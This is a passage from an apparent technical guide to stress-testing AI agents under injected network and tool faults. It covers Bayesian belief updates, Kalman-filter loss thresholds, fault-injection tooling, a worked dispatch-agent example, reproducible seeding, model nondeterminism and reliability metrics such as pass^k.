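Since the agent cannot see the state, the best it can do is keep a belief $b$, a probability for each state that might be the true one. After an action and an observation, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

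$$b'(s') \propto P(o \mid s', a) \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum predicts the world's new state, and the factor in front of it raises the probability of states that make the observation likely.

*ARQ with Cumulative Feedback to Compensate for Burst Errors* (2018), for example, models retransmission over a bursty link when neither the sender nor the receiver can observe whether the link is good or bad. They have to infer its state from which packets and acknowledgements get through.

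Bob's flight shows how much a belief can depend on assumptions about faults. Suppose that 10% of routes have only one flight, and that the search service cuts 20% of the longer lists down to one. The agent searches and sees a single flight at 500. Before the search, there was a 10% chance that the route had only one flight and an 18% chance (20% of the remaining 90%) that a longer list would be cut to one. The probability that the list is incomplete is therefore 18/28, or 64%.

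The agent may search again and see the same single flight. If transient faults cut each reply independently, the probability that the list is incomplete falls from 64% to 26%. If a permanent fault cuts every reply on that route, the second search adds no information, and the agent would need a different source, such as another airline website. Searching twice and then booking may therefore be sensible in a test with transient faults but not in one with permanent faults, even though the agent sees the same replies in both.

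When the travel date is missing, the agent has to decide whether asking Bob is worth his time. If a wrong booking carries a penalty of 300 and interrupting Bob carries a penalty of 10, the agent should ask whenever its best guess has more than a one-in-thirty chance of being wrong. A tester who sets these penalties in advance can judge whether a question was worthwhile and mark down an agent that asks about everything.

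For a small simulated world, a program can calculate the best possible policy and thus the highest score any agent could achieve with the information available. If an agent's score falls from 95% to 60% when information is removed, but the highest achievable score is now 62%, the agent is still performing close to the best possible level. The calculation becomes impractical as the number of possible states grows, and open-ended tasks have no predefined list of states.

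### How often measurements must arrive

For one class of hidden-state problems, theory gives an exact limit on how much loss a system can tolerate. Sinopoli and colleagues had in mind a vehicle that navigates using position readings from a network of wireless sensors. The true state $x$ changes at each step according to

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + w_t$$

where $w_t$ is random noise. If $a$ is greater than 1, the system is unstable, meaning that any error in the estimate grows by the factor $a$ at each step until a new measurement corrects it. A noisy measurement arrives with probability $\lambda$ (here a probability, not a request rate), independently at each step. The estimator is a Kalman filter, the standard method for combining a prediction with noisy measurements, and for this kind of system it is the best estimator possible.

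When a measurement arrives, it brings the expected squared error back down to a limited size. Each missing measurement multiplies the error by $a^2$ and adds some noise. A run of $k$ losses has a probability proportional to $(1-\lambda)^k$ and multiplies the squared error by $a^{2k}$, so its contribution to the average is proportional to

$$\left[a^2(1-\lambda)\right]^k$$

Adding up these contributions over all possible $k$ gives a finite total only if $a^2(1-\lambda)$ is below 1. Measurements must therefore arrive with a probability above

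$$\lambda_c = 1 - \frac{1}{a^2}$$

For $a = 1.5$, this critical arrival rate is about 56%. Below it, the expected squared error grows without limit. Sinopoli and colleagues simulated a system with a critical rate of 36% and found that raising the arrival rate from just below that level to just above it cut the error by roughly three orders of magnitude.

An arrival rate just above the threshold guarantees only that the expected error stays finite, and that error may still be far too large for a vehicle to steer by. A designer can lower the threshold by measuring more often. If the error grows by a factor of 1.5 per second, taking two measurements a second reduces the growth factor between measurements to about 1.22 and the threshold to 33%, provided the losses stay independent.

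For systems with several dimensions, Sinopoli and colleagues could generally give only upper and lower bounds on the critical rate. Mo and Sinopoli later calculated its exact value for a much wider class of systems in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2010).

Clustering changes the condition altogether. Huang and Dey studied the same problem with Gilbert-Elliott losses, and Wu, Shi and colleagues (2014), in *Kalman Filtering over Gilbert-Elliott Channels*, extended the analysis. In one dimension, the error stays bounded only if

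$$a^2(1-r) < 1$$

where $r$ is again the probability that a bad link recovers at the next step. The average loss rate does not appear. For $a = 1.5$, bursts must average less than 1.8 steps. A link that loses 40% of measurements independently meets its condition, since 60% arrive. A link that loses only 1%, but in bursts averaging ten, does not. Those bursts are rare, but the squared error grows faster during a burst than the probability of a longer burst shrinks. In several dimensions, the rate at which bursts begin can matter too, and Wu and colleagues prove that a curve in the plane of $p$ and $r$ separates the links on which the error stays bounded from the rest.

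*Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (Censi, 2009) shows that these thresholds depend on how one averages the error, so they don't mark a single point where a system breaks. The average absolute error stays finite whenever measurements arrive with a probability above $1 - 1/a$, which is 33% for $a = 1.5$. Between 33% and 56%, the average absolute error is finite but the average squared error is infinite, for the same estimator on the same link. Censi finds no critical rate under some other ways of averaging.

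Below the threshold, the average error across simulated runs can be an unreliable measure. It will always be finite, because runs end after a limited time, but a few runs with long losses dominate the mean squared error, so the mean from thirty runs may differ greatly from the mean of the next thirty. The median, or the share of runs that stay within an acceptable error, will be steadier and may show performance worsening gradually where the mean shows it worsening abruptly.

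The theorem applies to robots, vehicles and tracking systems whose errors grow in a known way. The 56% figure can't be used to estimate how many search replies a booking agent needs, because the gap between an airline's database and the agent's information about it does not grow by a constant factor every second.

### What a delivered message does to an agent

In every link model above, a message either arrives or does not. The Kalman filter results also depend on the receiver knowing which measurements are missing, an assumption Wu and colleagues state explicitly. Silent faults, such as Bob's shortened flight list, violate that assumption.

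None of these models predicts how a language model will interpret a damaged message. Given the same single flight at 500, one language model might search again and another might book. A POMDP can show which choice is better under stated assumptions, but a particular language model's choice depends on its training, its instructions and perhaps the wording of the reply. Hu and colleagues describe a related difficulty in teams of agents, where delivery status does not show how an update affects the receiver's next reasoning step. An update may arrive safely after the receiver has already reasoned from old information.

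They suggest estimating a message's value by experiment, comparing task outcomes when the message is available with outcomes when it is withheld or delayed, and matching everything else as closely as possible. Each condition needs many runs for a language-model agent, because its output can vary even when its input does not.

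## Building the environment and making runs repeatable

To repeat a stress test, testers must be able to inject the same faults again. They must also choose where to inject them, because software between the injection point and the agent can change or hide the faults.

### Packets and what becomes of them

Linux includes NetEm, an emulator that, like Dummynet, degrades real traffic. According to the Linux manual's *tc-netem(8)*, it can delay, drop, duplicate, damage and reorder the packets that leave a computer, and it can limit the link's speed. Its option for bursty loss takes the parameters of the Gilbert-Elliott model, so entering $p$ = 1.11% and $r$ = 10% reproduces the earlier example of a link that loses 10% of packets in bursts averaging ten.

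A filter can restrict the impairment to packets bound for one address. Testers of agents with hosted models usually need this, because otherwise they degrade the links to the airline and the model together and can't tell which one caused a failure. Setting only jitter can also reorder packets, because later packets overtake earlier ones when the jitter is large compared with the gap between them.

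Packet loss usually reaches a language-model agent only as a slow reply or a timeout because most web requests travel over TCP. TCP numbers the data, waits for the receiver to acknowledge it, and resends it if no acknowledgement comes. The receiver discards packets that fail a checksum, so the sender resends damaged packets just as it resends lost ones.

A connection can be delayed much longer than the outage that caused the delay. Under TCP's standard rule, a computer opening a connection waits one second before resending its first packet, then doubles the wait after each failure, so it tries at 0, 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 seconds. If the link is down for the first 35 seconds, the connection opens at 63 seconds, and an agent whose software gives up after 30 seconds gets a timeout.

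This rule interacts badly with NetEm's bursts because NetEm advances the link's state once per packet rather than over time. If an opening connection is the only traffic, only its own retries can end the burst. With the settings above, the first six attempts all fail for 5.9% of connections, causing a wait of at least a minute. On a link that loses 10% of packets independently, this happens to one connection in a million. A tester who chose "10% loss in short bursts" may not expect such long waits to be this common.

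Live video, voice and many robot data streams don't resend lost packets, because late data is useless, so a lost packet means missing content. But to test how a language-model agent copes with a missing paragraph, testers have to remove the paragraph at a higher layer. They also can't assume that each network problem matches a single fault at that layer, because *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) found a many-to-many relation between network disturbances and the faults that agents see.

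Testers can also replay a recording of a real link, with its delays and gaps in their original order. A recording preserves the long outages that a two-state model misses. However, it captures how the network responded to that day's traffic, so a replay won't show the longer queues that a system sending more data would have caused. Repeated runs on the same recording also test the system against only one sample of network conditions.

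A packet-level simulator such as ns-3, which is open source and widely used in network research, computes queues from the traffic the system actually sends. It suits learned network controllers and large fleets of vehicles. If the system includes a language model, testers must either pause the simulated clock while the model computes, so that its computation adds no delay in the test, or keep the simulator in step with real time and lose exact repeatability. Radio emulators go further by passing the signals of real radios through hardware that imitates distance, obstacles and movement. This is worthwhile for a drone, whose radio reacts to a fading signal, but a booking agent is affected only by the resulting delay.

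### Faults above the network

At the higher layers, testers intercept whole messages. *When Agentic Executions Fail* put interceptors at four boundaries: an agent's tools, its model calls, its safety checks and the tasks it delegates to other agents. Each injection specifies a boundary, the input and call number that trigger it, and the alteration to make. The researchers placed the interceptors identically in five systems and made sure each fault could have an effect. For example, when they sent a call to the wrong tool, they chose one that behaved differently from the right tool.

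A tester can intercept one agent's report to another and drop, delay, duplicate or shorten it. For a single agent, the tester usually intercepts traffic at a proxy between the agent and its tools. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a proxy that records the real replies from one run and then replays them with exactly one changed, which makes it easier to trace a bad result to its cause. This works only while the agent makes the same calls as before. After the changed reply, it may make a new call for which there is no recorded reply.

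A proxy can inject a fault before or after the tool runs. *Chaos Testing*, the documentation for Strands Agents' agent-testing toolkit, lists timeouts among the faults that cancel the call before the tool runs. A booking test that uses this timeout cannot produce the case where the airline makes the booking but the confirmation is lost. The simulated back office in Sakib's *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) has a separate fault for that case, in which the tool makes the change and then reports a timeout.

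The model's service can also fail. The Strands toolkit can replace a model's reply with a refusal or an empty message, or cut off a structured answer partway through. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) mentions another tool, AgentChaos, which lowered success rates by up to 50 points by altering traffic between the agent's software and the model's service.

With robots and vehicles, testers can alter the readings between the sensor and the control software. The simulator keeps the true position, while the robot receives a late, noisy or frozen one. Software that checks time stamps can detect an old camera frame if it keeps its original stamp, but an old frame with a new stamp is a silent fault.

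### A worked example: dispatching repair crews

Suppose a power company wants to test an agent that sends out repair crews. Three stations, North, East and South, report how many homes have lost power, and two crews wait at a depot. The company wants one crew at each of the two worst-hit stations. All reports and orders pass over an unreliable link.

One of the tasks starts with North reporting 400 homes, East 150 and South 900. An hour earlier, South reported only 90. The right answer is to send one crew to South and one to North. The environment stores the current and previous reports, the crews' orders and a clock in a small database, and makes a fresh copy of it for every run.

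The tester needs 40 such tasks and can generate most of them by changing the numbers and the stations. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this in *NetConfArena* for agents that configure networks of emulated routers, turning 96 templates into 480 tasks by varying addresses and other parameters so that a memorised answer would not work. The tester should then finalise the set before running anything, as Kraishan did after drawing 24 tasks from 312 suitable ones. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to drop a task once its results look odd.

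**Tools.** The agent can read a station's report, order a free crew to a station, list the current orders, wait, or telephone a station or the depot. A call over the link takes one simulated minute if it works and five if it times out. A telephone call takes ten minutes and always works. The agent has an hour. Collecting three reports and giving two orders by telephone takes 50 minutes, so every task can be solved even on a very bad link. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) similarly gives each of its 30 tasks another route to the answer.

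If each step takes a fixed amount of simulated time, the speed of the model's servers doesn't affect the result. But a slow model isn't penalized either, so a company that cares about the agent's own speed would need a real clock.

**Fault profile.** At the five severity levels, each call over the link has a 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40% chance of a fault. Half of the faults in reading a report are timeouts, and the other half return the station's previous report with its original timestamp. When an order has a fault, either the order or only its confirmation is lost, with equal probability, and the agent sees the same timeout in both cases. If the agent simply repeats an order for South that went through, both crews go to South and North gets none. Every fault is transient, so the tester would need another profile for lasting faults.

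When the agent finishes or the hour runs out, a checker program reads the database and returns 1 if one crew has orders for South and the other for North, and 0 otherwise. The score does not depend on what the agent says about its work. Liu and colleagues also test the final state of the network, using tests hidden from the agent, and count a task as passed only if every test succeeds.

**Log.** For each call, the environment records the simulated time, the tool and its arguments, the true reply, the reply the agent received, and whether a fault fired. It also has to record what the agent learned afterwards because, as *SSCBench* (2026) points out, two runs can contain the same fault and end the same way even though the agents had different information. For example, two agents might both fail after an outdated report from South. One lists the orders and never sees the figure of 900, while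 the other telephones South, hears the figure and still sends the crew to East, ignoring evidence that the first agent never had.

The log must distinguish injected faults from real ones, since bugs in the environment or problems with the model's service can also cause failures. Iannillo and colleagues mark each altered reply with a header for this purpose. The agent's software has to remove any such mark before passing the reply to the model, because the mark could reveal that the run is a test.

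The runs at severity 0 serve as the baseline. The tester can compare a few of these runs with runs that bypass the injection software, to check whether the software itself disturbs the agent. Iannillo and colleagues did this on a large scale and estimated that their proxy added 0.1 to 0.5 seconds to each tool call, while a model's turn typically took 2 to 15 seconds. None of their 18 score comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing, but one agent scored slightly lower through the proxy, so a small effect remains possible.

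With five severities, 40 tasks and five runs of each, every agent needs

$$5 \times 40 \times 5 = 1{,}000 \text{ runs}$$

or 200 at each severity. Many of these will contain no fault. An agent that makes only the five necessary calls (three reports and two orders) can expect the following exposure:

| Severity | Chance of at least one fault in five calls | Expected runs with a fault, out of 200 |
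|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 41% | 82 |
| 20% | 67% | 134 |
| 30% | 83% | 166 |
| 40% | 92% | 184 |

At 10% severity, more than half of the runs are null runs, so the overall success rate will look good even if the agent handles faults badly.

The faults that fire can also differ from the profile the tester wrote. In Iannillo and colleagues' experiment, permanent wrong values made up 12.5% of the profile but 28.9% of the faults that fired, because agents kept calling a tool that seemed to work. Intermittent faults made up 8.0% of the profile but only 6 of the 1,905 faults that fired. Of the 450 runs with injection enabled, 55 contained no fault. In 29, the agent never called a tool, and in the other 26, the injector had selected an intermittent fault that never became active.

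### Why one seed can produce different faults

A fault injector that starts from a fixed seed and draws the next random number at every call can reliably repeat a random fault schedule only if the runs make the same calls in the same order. This method is therefore unsuitable for comparing agents that behave differently, which is the purpose of the test.

Suppose the severity is 20%, so a call has a fault if its random number is below 0.20. The table shows what happens when agents A and B start with the same seed.

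| Random number | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | Reads North: works | Lists the orders: works |
| 0.08 | Reads East: **fault** | Reads North: **fault** |
| 0.91 | Reads South: works | Reads North again: works |
| 0.45 | Reads East again: works | Reads East: works |
| 0.17 | Orders a crew to South: **fault** | Reads South: **fault** |

Agent B made one harmless extra call at the start, which moved every later fault to a different place. If the last fault gives B the outdated report from South, B has a much harder problem than A, which only has to find out whether its order went through.

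Gupta's published algorithm draws a random number at each tool call, so it has this weakness if all the numbers come from one stream. Iannillo and colleagues' injector has this weakness too.

Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, describe the same problem in simulated epidemics. Researchers run an epidemic with and without a vaccine, using the same seed, and attribute the difference to the vaccine. But even if the vaccine has no effect, the program draws one extra random number per vaccinated person to check whether it worked. That shifts every later draw, so different people catch the disease and recover at different times.

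Over many seeds, each agent still meets faults at the intended rate, so averages remain valid, just as each simulated epidemic is valid on its own. But the runs are no longer properly paired, because run 17 of agent A and run 17 of agent B share a seed but meet different faults. A tester can check for this problem by adding a placebo call that does nothing and seeing whether the faults on the other calls change.

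One remedy is to attach the fault to a named tool. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) specify for each task which tool will fail and exactly what it will return, so every model gets the same altered reply. Where an agent could avoid the fault by using an equivalent tool, they attach it to the whole group, and it affects whichever tool the agent calls first. This makes the models' exposure to the fault nearly equal, which suits questions about recovery. But it also removes any benefit from choosing a reliable tool in the first place, and a single planned fault can't show how an agent copes with a link that fails at some average rate.

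For a failing link, it is better to compute each random number from the identity of the call:

$$u = h(\text{seed}, \text{task}, \text{tool}, \text{station}, n)$$

Here $h$ is a hash function, which turns its inputs into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but is always the same for the same inputs. The counter $n$ is 1 for the first call to that tool and station, 2 for the second, and so on. Agents A and B now get the same result the first time they read South, whatever they did before. If $n$ counted all of the agent's calls, the extra call would again shift every later result.

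Buffalo and colleagues recommend this method for simulations, and Sakib applied it to a tool-using agent. Sakib's key contains the tool, the record it acts on and the repeat number. It leaves out free text, so an agent cannot get a new draw by rewording its request.

The key should also leave out anything the tester wants to compare. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* computes each fault's seed from details that include the task, trial, step, recovery method and severity. Every method is tested with the same trial seeds, but because the method is part of the key, two methods will generally draw different faults at the same step. Their runs are therefore less closely matched than the shared seeds suggest.

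Leaving severity out also lets the environment compare the same $u$ with 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so any call that has a fault at 10% has one at every higher severity too. Differences between neighbouring severities then come from added faults rather than a completely new set.

Keyed draws don't make two runs identical. An agent that has already sent a crew sees a different list of orders from one that has not. An agent also meets a permanent fault more often if it keeps calling the broken tool. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, an agent that planned several calls at a time met 8.6 faults per run on average, and two others met 2.3 and 1.8. Those differences come from the agents' own choices, so a tester should report them rather than try to remove them.

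Bursty links need another change, because a counter doesn't track time. The tester can use the seed to generate the link's good and bad periods in advance, then look up the state at the simulated minute of each call. Two agents that call at minute 12 then find the link in the same state, and an agent can wait for a bad period to end.

### How much pairing helps

Sakib splits the variance of an agent's score $R$ on a task into two parts:

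$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \sigma^2_{\text{env}} + \sigma^2_{\text{pol}}$$

The term $\sigma^2_{\text{env}}$ is the variance from the fault schedule, since some schedules are harder than others, and $\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}$ is the remaining variance, including the model's randomness. If two runs of the agent use separate schedules, the difference between their scores has variance $2(\sigma^2_{\text{env}} + \sigma^2_{\text{pol}})$. If they share a schedule, the variance is $2\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}$. When schedules account for 30% of the total variance, a tester who doesn't pair runs by schedule needs about 1.4 times as many runs for the same precision.

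That result concerns runs of one agent. In a comparison of two agents, pairing helps to the extent that the same schedules are hard for both, so it does little if one agent struggles with timeouts and the other with outdated reports.

It is better to give each dispatch task five schedules, one per run, and to give every agent the same five. If all five runs of a task used one schedule, the average at each severity would rest on 40 schedules instead of 200. Even with five schedules, when an agent fails on the third, a tester can't tell from one run whether the schedule was hard or the agent was inconsistent. Sakib dealt with this in a side experiment on 16 tasks, running eight schedules eight times each, and a tester could do the same for a handful of dispatch tasks.

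### Why temperature zero is not enough

Even with identical faults, the agent may act differently from run to run. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most probable one. The model's output often varies between runs even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable token.

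Part of the cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. On a computer, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ is 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ is 0.1. But multiplying the same two large tables of numbers repeatedly on the same graphics chip gives exactly the same result every time, as Horace He showed in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). This means the explanation many engineers assumed, that these chips do thousands of additions at once and finish them in an unpredictable order, is incomplete.

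Outputs vary mainly because of other users' requests. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects the order in which the chip adds up the numbers for each request, which slightly changes the rounding and occasionally changes which token comes out as the most probable. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes He's conclusion that this explains why nearly all model services are unpredictable, whatever type of chip they use.

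In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, He's team sent one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, they got the same answer every time, but the model ran somewhat slower. Woo and colleagues also used software that returns identical tokens for identical requests.

Testers who run an open model on their own machines can therefore repeat an entire run, but only if the tools also return exactly the same text. A timestamp or random order number in a tool's reply is enough to change what the model does next. Testers who rent a model from a provider usually can't control the batching.

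A perfectly repeatable agent is most useful for debugging and for experiments that change one detail, such as the wording of an error message. It is not always the right thing to test, because it shows only one path per schedule and customers will normally use the agent with some randomness switched on.

### How much agents vary without injected faults

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report the largest measurement of this variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent repairs real software and automated tests check the repair. They combined three models with two kinds of agent software and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on every task without injecting any faults, for a total of 60,000 runs.

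Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, and the standard deviation was typically about 1.5 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not reliably reduce the standard deviation, and it cut one model's average success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. They calculated that, at typical variation, detecting a real improvement of 2 points takes about nine full runs of each agent.

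Runs usually diverged within the first 1% of the text. In one case at temperature zero, two runs of the same task matched for 93 tokens. Then the model wrote about searching for a particular piece of code in the first run, and about checking the source code more generally in the second. In the first run, it searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory and succeeded.

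An average can hide this inconsistency. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a typical attempt but only 15.5% in all five attempts.

The dispatch test has 40 tasks instead of 500, so its scores will be noisier. If its tasks vary as much as the software tasks did, a standard deviation of 1.5 points becomes about 5.3 points for one pass and 2.4 for the average of five passes, so a 2-point drop between two severities would be weak evidence of a real difference.

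Resetting the environment doesn't remove this variation. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, restores the same starting state before every run, and one model's score on a single task still ranged from 0.000 to 0.679.

### Memory limits that change the score

The computer the agent works on can also make results vary. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark where agents work by typing commands. Anthropic had noticed that its scores did not match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of its tasks were failing for reasons mostly unrelated to the model.

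The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system shut down any task that exceeded that amount, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses. Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six settings, from this strict limit to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

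When the limit rose from the strict ceiling to three times the recommended amount, errors fell to 2.1%, but the success rate changed no more than chance would explain. Most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4 points, because the agent could use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of standard software packages. Under a tight limit, the installation runs out of memory before the model has written any of its solution, but a model that writes the mathematics from scratch can still succeed.

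The experiment is therefore a test of operational stress as well as a study of noise. The memory limit is the impairment, and its size determines the severity. An agent's result depends partly on whether its usual method fits within the limit, so changing the limit could reverse the ranking of two agents. The effect also depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench, which needs less memory, raising memory to five times the baseline increased scores by only 1.54 points.

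For the dispatch test, the tester should therefore set and publish both the memory guaranteed to each run and the limit at which the system stops it. The tester also has to decide beforehand how to treat crashes. If the simulator crashes, the run is invalid and the tester can repeat it with the same fault schedule. If the agent exceeds a limit that the tester set on purpose, the run should count as a failure.

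Anthropic's engineers also noticed that success rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because the model's service slows down when it is busy, though they had not measured this formally. They recommend running tests at several times of day and on several days, and being sceptical of leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the setups match.

### Hosted models that change during a test

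A provider can change the software, settings or hardware behind a hosted model without changing its name. The research group Epoch AI found differences when it ran the same open models through different providers and kept everything else constant. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, and some returned empty or shortened replies. A few replies took longer than ten minutes and timed out. One service never received the setting for how much the model should reason, so its scores were the same at all three levels.

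Several of these problems look exactly like injected faults. A shortened reply from the model's provider during a null run would lower the baseline and make the agent seem more robust under stress than it is. This is another reason to log every error, including those nobody scheduled.

Epoch AI also found that providers served a newer model noticeably worse than established ones, and noted that launches often have bugs that providers fix over time. An agent tested in launch week and again a month later may therefore improve even though the model hasn't changed. If the tester ran all the null runs in the first week and the severe-fault runs later, these fixes would hide some of the damage from the faults.

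Testers can reduce this risk by requesting a dated version of the model where the provider offers one, and by recording the provider and every setting. They should also run all five severities each day. Repeating a small set of null tasks every day gives some warning of a change. If the success rate on those tasks moves by more than its usual variation while the agent's code and the fault schedules stay the same, testers should check the model's service first.

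## How reliability under stress is measured and compared

For each agent, the dispatch test produces 1,000 results, each a 1 or a 0, and a log of every run. The tester has to condense these into a few measures, and the choice of measures matters because an agent can lead on one and trail on another.

### Average success and repeated success

The success rate is the number of successful runs divided by the number of runs. It doesn't show whether an agent fails occasionally on every task or always on the same few.

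Suppose two agents both average 80%. An erratic agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task, while a predictable agent always succeeds on four tasks in five and always fails on the fifth. The measure pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ runs of the same task, separates them. If $\rho_i$ is the agent's true probability of success on task $i$, and there are $M$ tasks, then

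$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\rho_i^k$$

A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds.

| | Erratic agent | Predictable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass^5 (all five runs succeed) | 33% | 80% |
| pass@5 (at least one of five succeeds) | 99.97% | 80% |

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) prefer agents that fail predictably, because developers can investigate a fixed set of failures and add safeguards against them. But an agent that fails erratically may be more useful where someone can recognise a failure and safely try again.

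The benchmark τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers, introduced pass^k in 2024. This measure is the chance that an agent succeeds in all $k$ attempts at a task. Raising the average success rate to the power $k$ gives pass^k only if every task is equally hard for the agent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that pass^k is otherwise higher. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks and in all eight attempts at 25% of those tasks. If the tasks had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have been very reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

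Newer models can be inconsistent too. GLM-5.3-Flash made three attempts at each task in one group of 48 from *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analysis. It succeeded in all three attempts on 31% of these tasks and in at least one on 54%.

Testers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If they raise each task's observed success rate to the power $k$, chance variation in those rates pushes the result up. With five runs per task, this method would on average give the erratic agent a pass^5 of 48% instead of 33%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, recommend an unbiased estimate. For a task with $c$ successes in $n$ runs, it is

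$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. Four successes in five runs give a pass^3 of 4/10, or 40%, where the simpler method gives 51%. When $k$ equals $n$, the estimate is just the share of tasks without a single failure. *DeltaScience* (2026) calculates pass^5 this way for its 65 scientific tasks.

A pass^5 of 33% could come from an agent that always succeeds on a third of the tasks and always fails the rest, so testers should report pass^5 alongside the success rate. In a stress test, they also need to state whether the repeated runs of each task used the same fault schedule, since some schedules are harder than others.

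Some studies report how often two runs agree, but runs can often agree by chance. *LEAF* (2026), a test of robot control, gave agents a second run under identical conditions at tasks they had failed. The outcomes matched in 90% of pairs for Claude Opus 5.5 and 72% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Two independent runs that each have an 83% chance of success would also match 72% of the time, so Sonnet's figure doesn't demonstrate much consistency.

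### Loss under stress

The retention ratio compares an agent with itself. If $P(\sigma)$ is its success rate at severity $\sigma$,

$$\text{retention} = \frac{P(\sigma)}{P(0)} \qquad \text{normalized drop} = \frac{P(0)-P(\sigma)}{P(0)} = 1 - \text{retention}$$

Suppose faults reduce one agent's success rate from 90% to 60% and another's from 50% to 45%.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
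| Success without faults | 90% | 50% |
| Success with faults | 60% | 45% |
| Retention ratio | 67% | 90% |
| Normalized drop | 33% | 10% |

The second agent retains more, but the first is still the better choice at this severity because it completes more tasks. Bansal and Gangwani report an extreme case in which simulated robots never communicate. These robots have a normalized drop of 0% under every network impairment because they have no messages to lose, but they reach only 3.6% of their navigation waypoints, compared with 96.7% for robots that communicate over a perfect network.

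The ratio is also less precise than the rates it compares. With 200 independent runs in each condition, the second agent's retention of 90% would be uncertain by about 19 percentage points either way. Rabanser and colleagues cap the ratio at 1, which biases it slightly downward. If faults have no effect on an agent, its ratio will be above 1 by chance about half the time, and the cap lowers those results to 1 but leaves the ones below 1 unchanged.

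A single severity can't show how quickly performance falls. For that, testers plot a degradation curve and sometimes summarise it by its average height, which is the area under the curve divided by the range of severities:

$$A = \frac{1}{\sigma_{\max}}\int_0^{\sigma_{\max}} P(\sigma)\,d\sigma$$

Bansal and Gangwani measure performance at 11 evenly spaced severities. With the five severities of the dispatch test, two very different curves could have the same area:

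| Chance of a fault per call | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | Average height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that declines steadily | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| Agent that collapses | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 10% | 70% |

If the tester had stopped at 20% severity, the averages would be 80% and 90%, and the collapsing agent would look better. The area under the curve therefore depends on where the test ends, and it gives every severity equal weight. A company that knows how often its link is in each condition can weight the curve by those frequencies. Bansal and Gangwani also report how the ranking of methods changes with severity, which helps when nobody knows what the link will be like.

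### Recovery and its cost

The recovery rate covers only exposed runs, in which at least one fault reached the system:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{exposed runs that succeeded}}{\text{exposed runs}}$$

Gupta counts individual faults instead of runs. He compared two kinds of agent software: ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion, which adds a step where the model reviews its own failures. ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and Reflexion agents from 35 of 52 (67%). Even if the faults were independent, the 14-point gap would be uncertain by about 17 points, so it is only weak evidence for ReAct. His count also leaves out altered replies, such as Bob's shortened flight list, so these rates describe recovery from explicit errors only.

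A recovery rate can make an agent look worse or better than it is. An agent that fails 10% of tasks without any faults will probably fail some runs exposed to a fault for reasons unrelated to the fault. Other exposed runs succeed because the fault was harmless, perhaps in a call whose result the agent didn't need.

In tests of ordinary software, the failure rate also depends on which runs are counted. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) inserted bugs into OpenStack, a cloud-computing platform. With one set of 43 bugs, 39 became active and 21 runs had an observable failure. The failure rate was 49% of all runs but 54% of runs with an active bug. Some active bugs had no visible effect.

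*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that testers should observe recovery during the run, because a final result of 0 doesn't show when the run became unrecoverable or whether the agent missed a chance to fix it. If South's report is out of date, for example, testers can check the log to see whether the dispatch agent noticed before or after it sent the crew. The paper also cites experiments by Vogel and colleagues in which the effect of a fault changed over successive failures, so a recovery rate for the first fault may not hold for the third.

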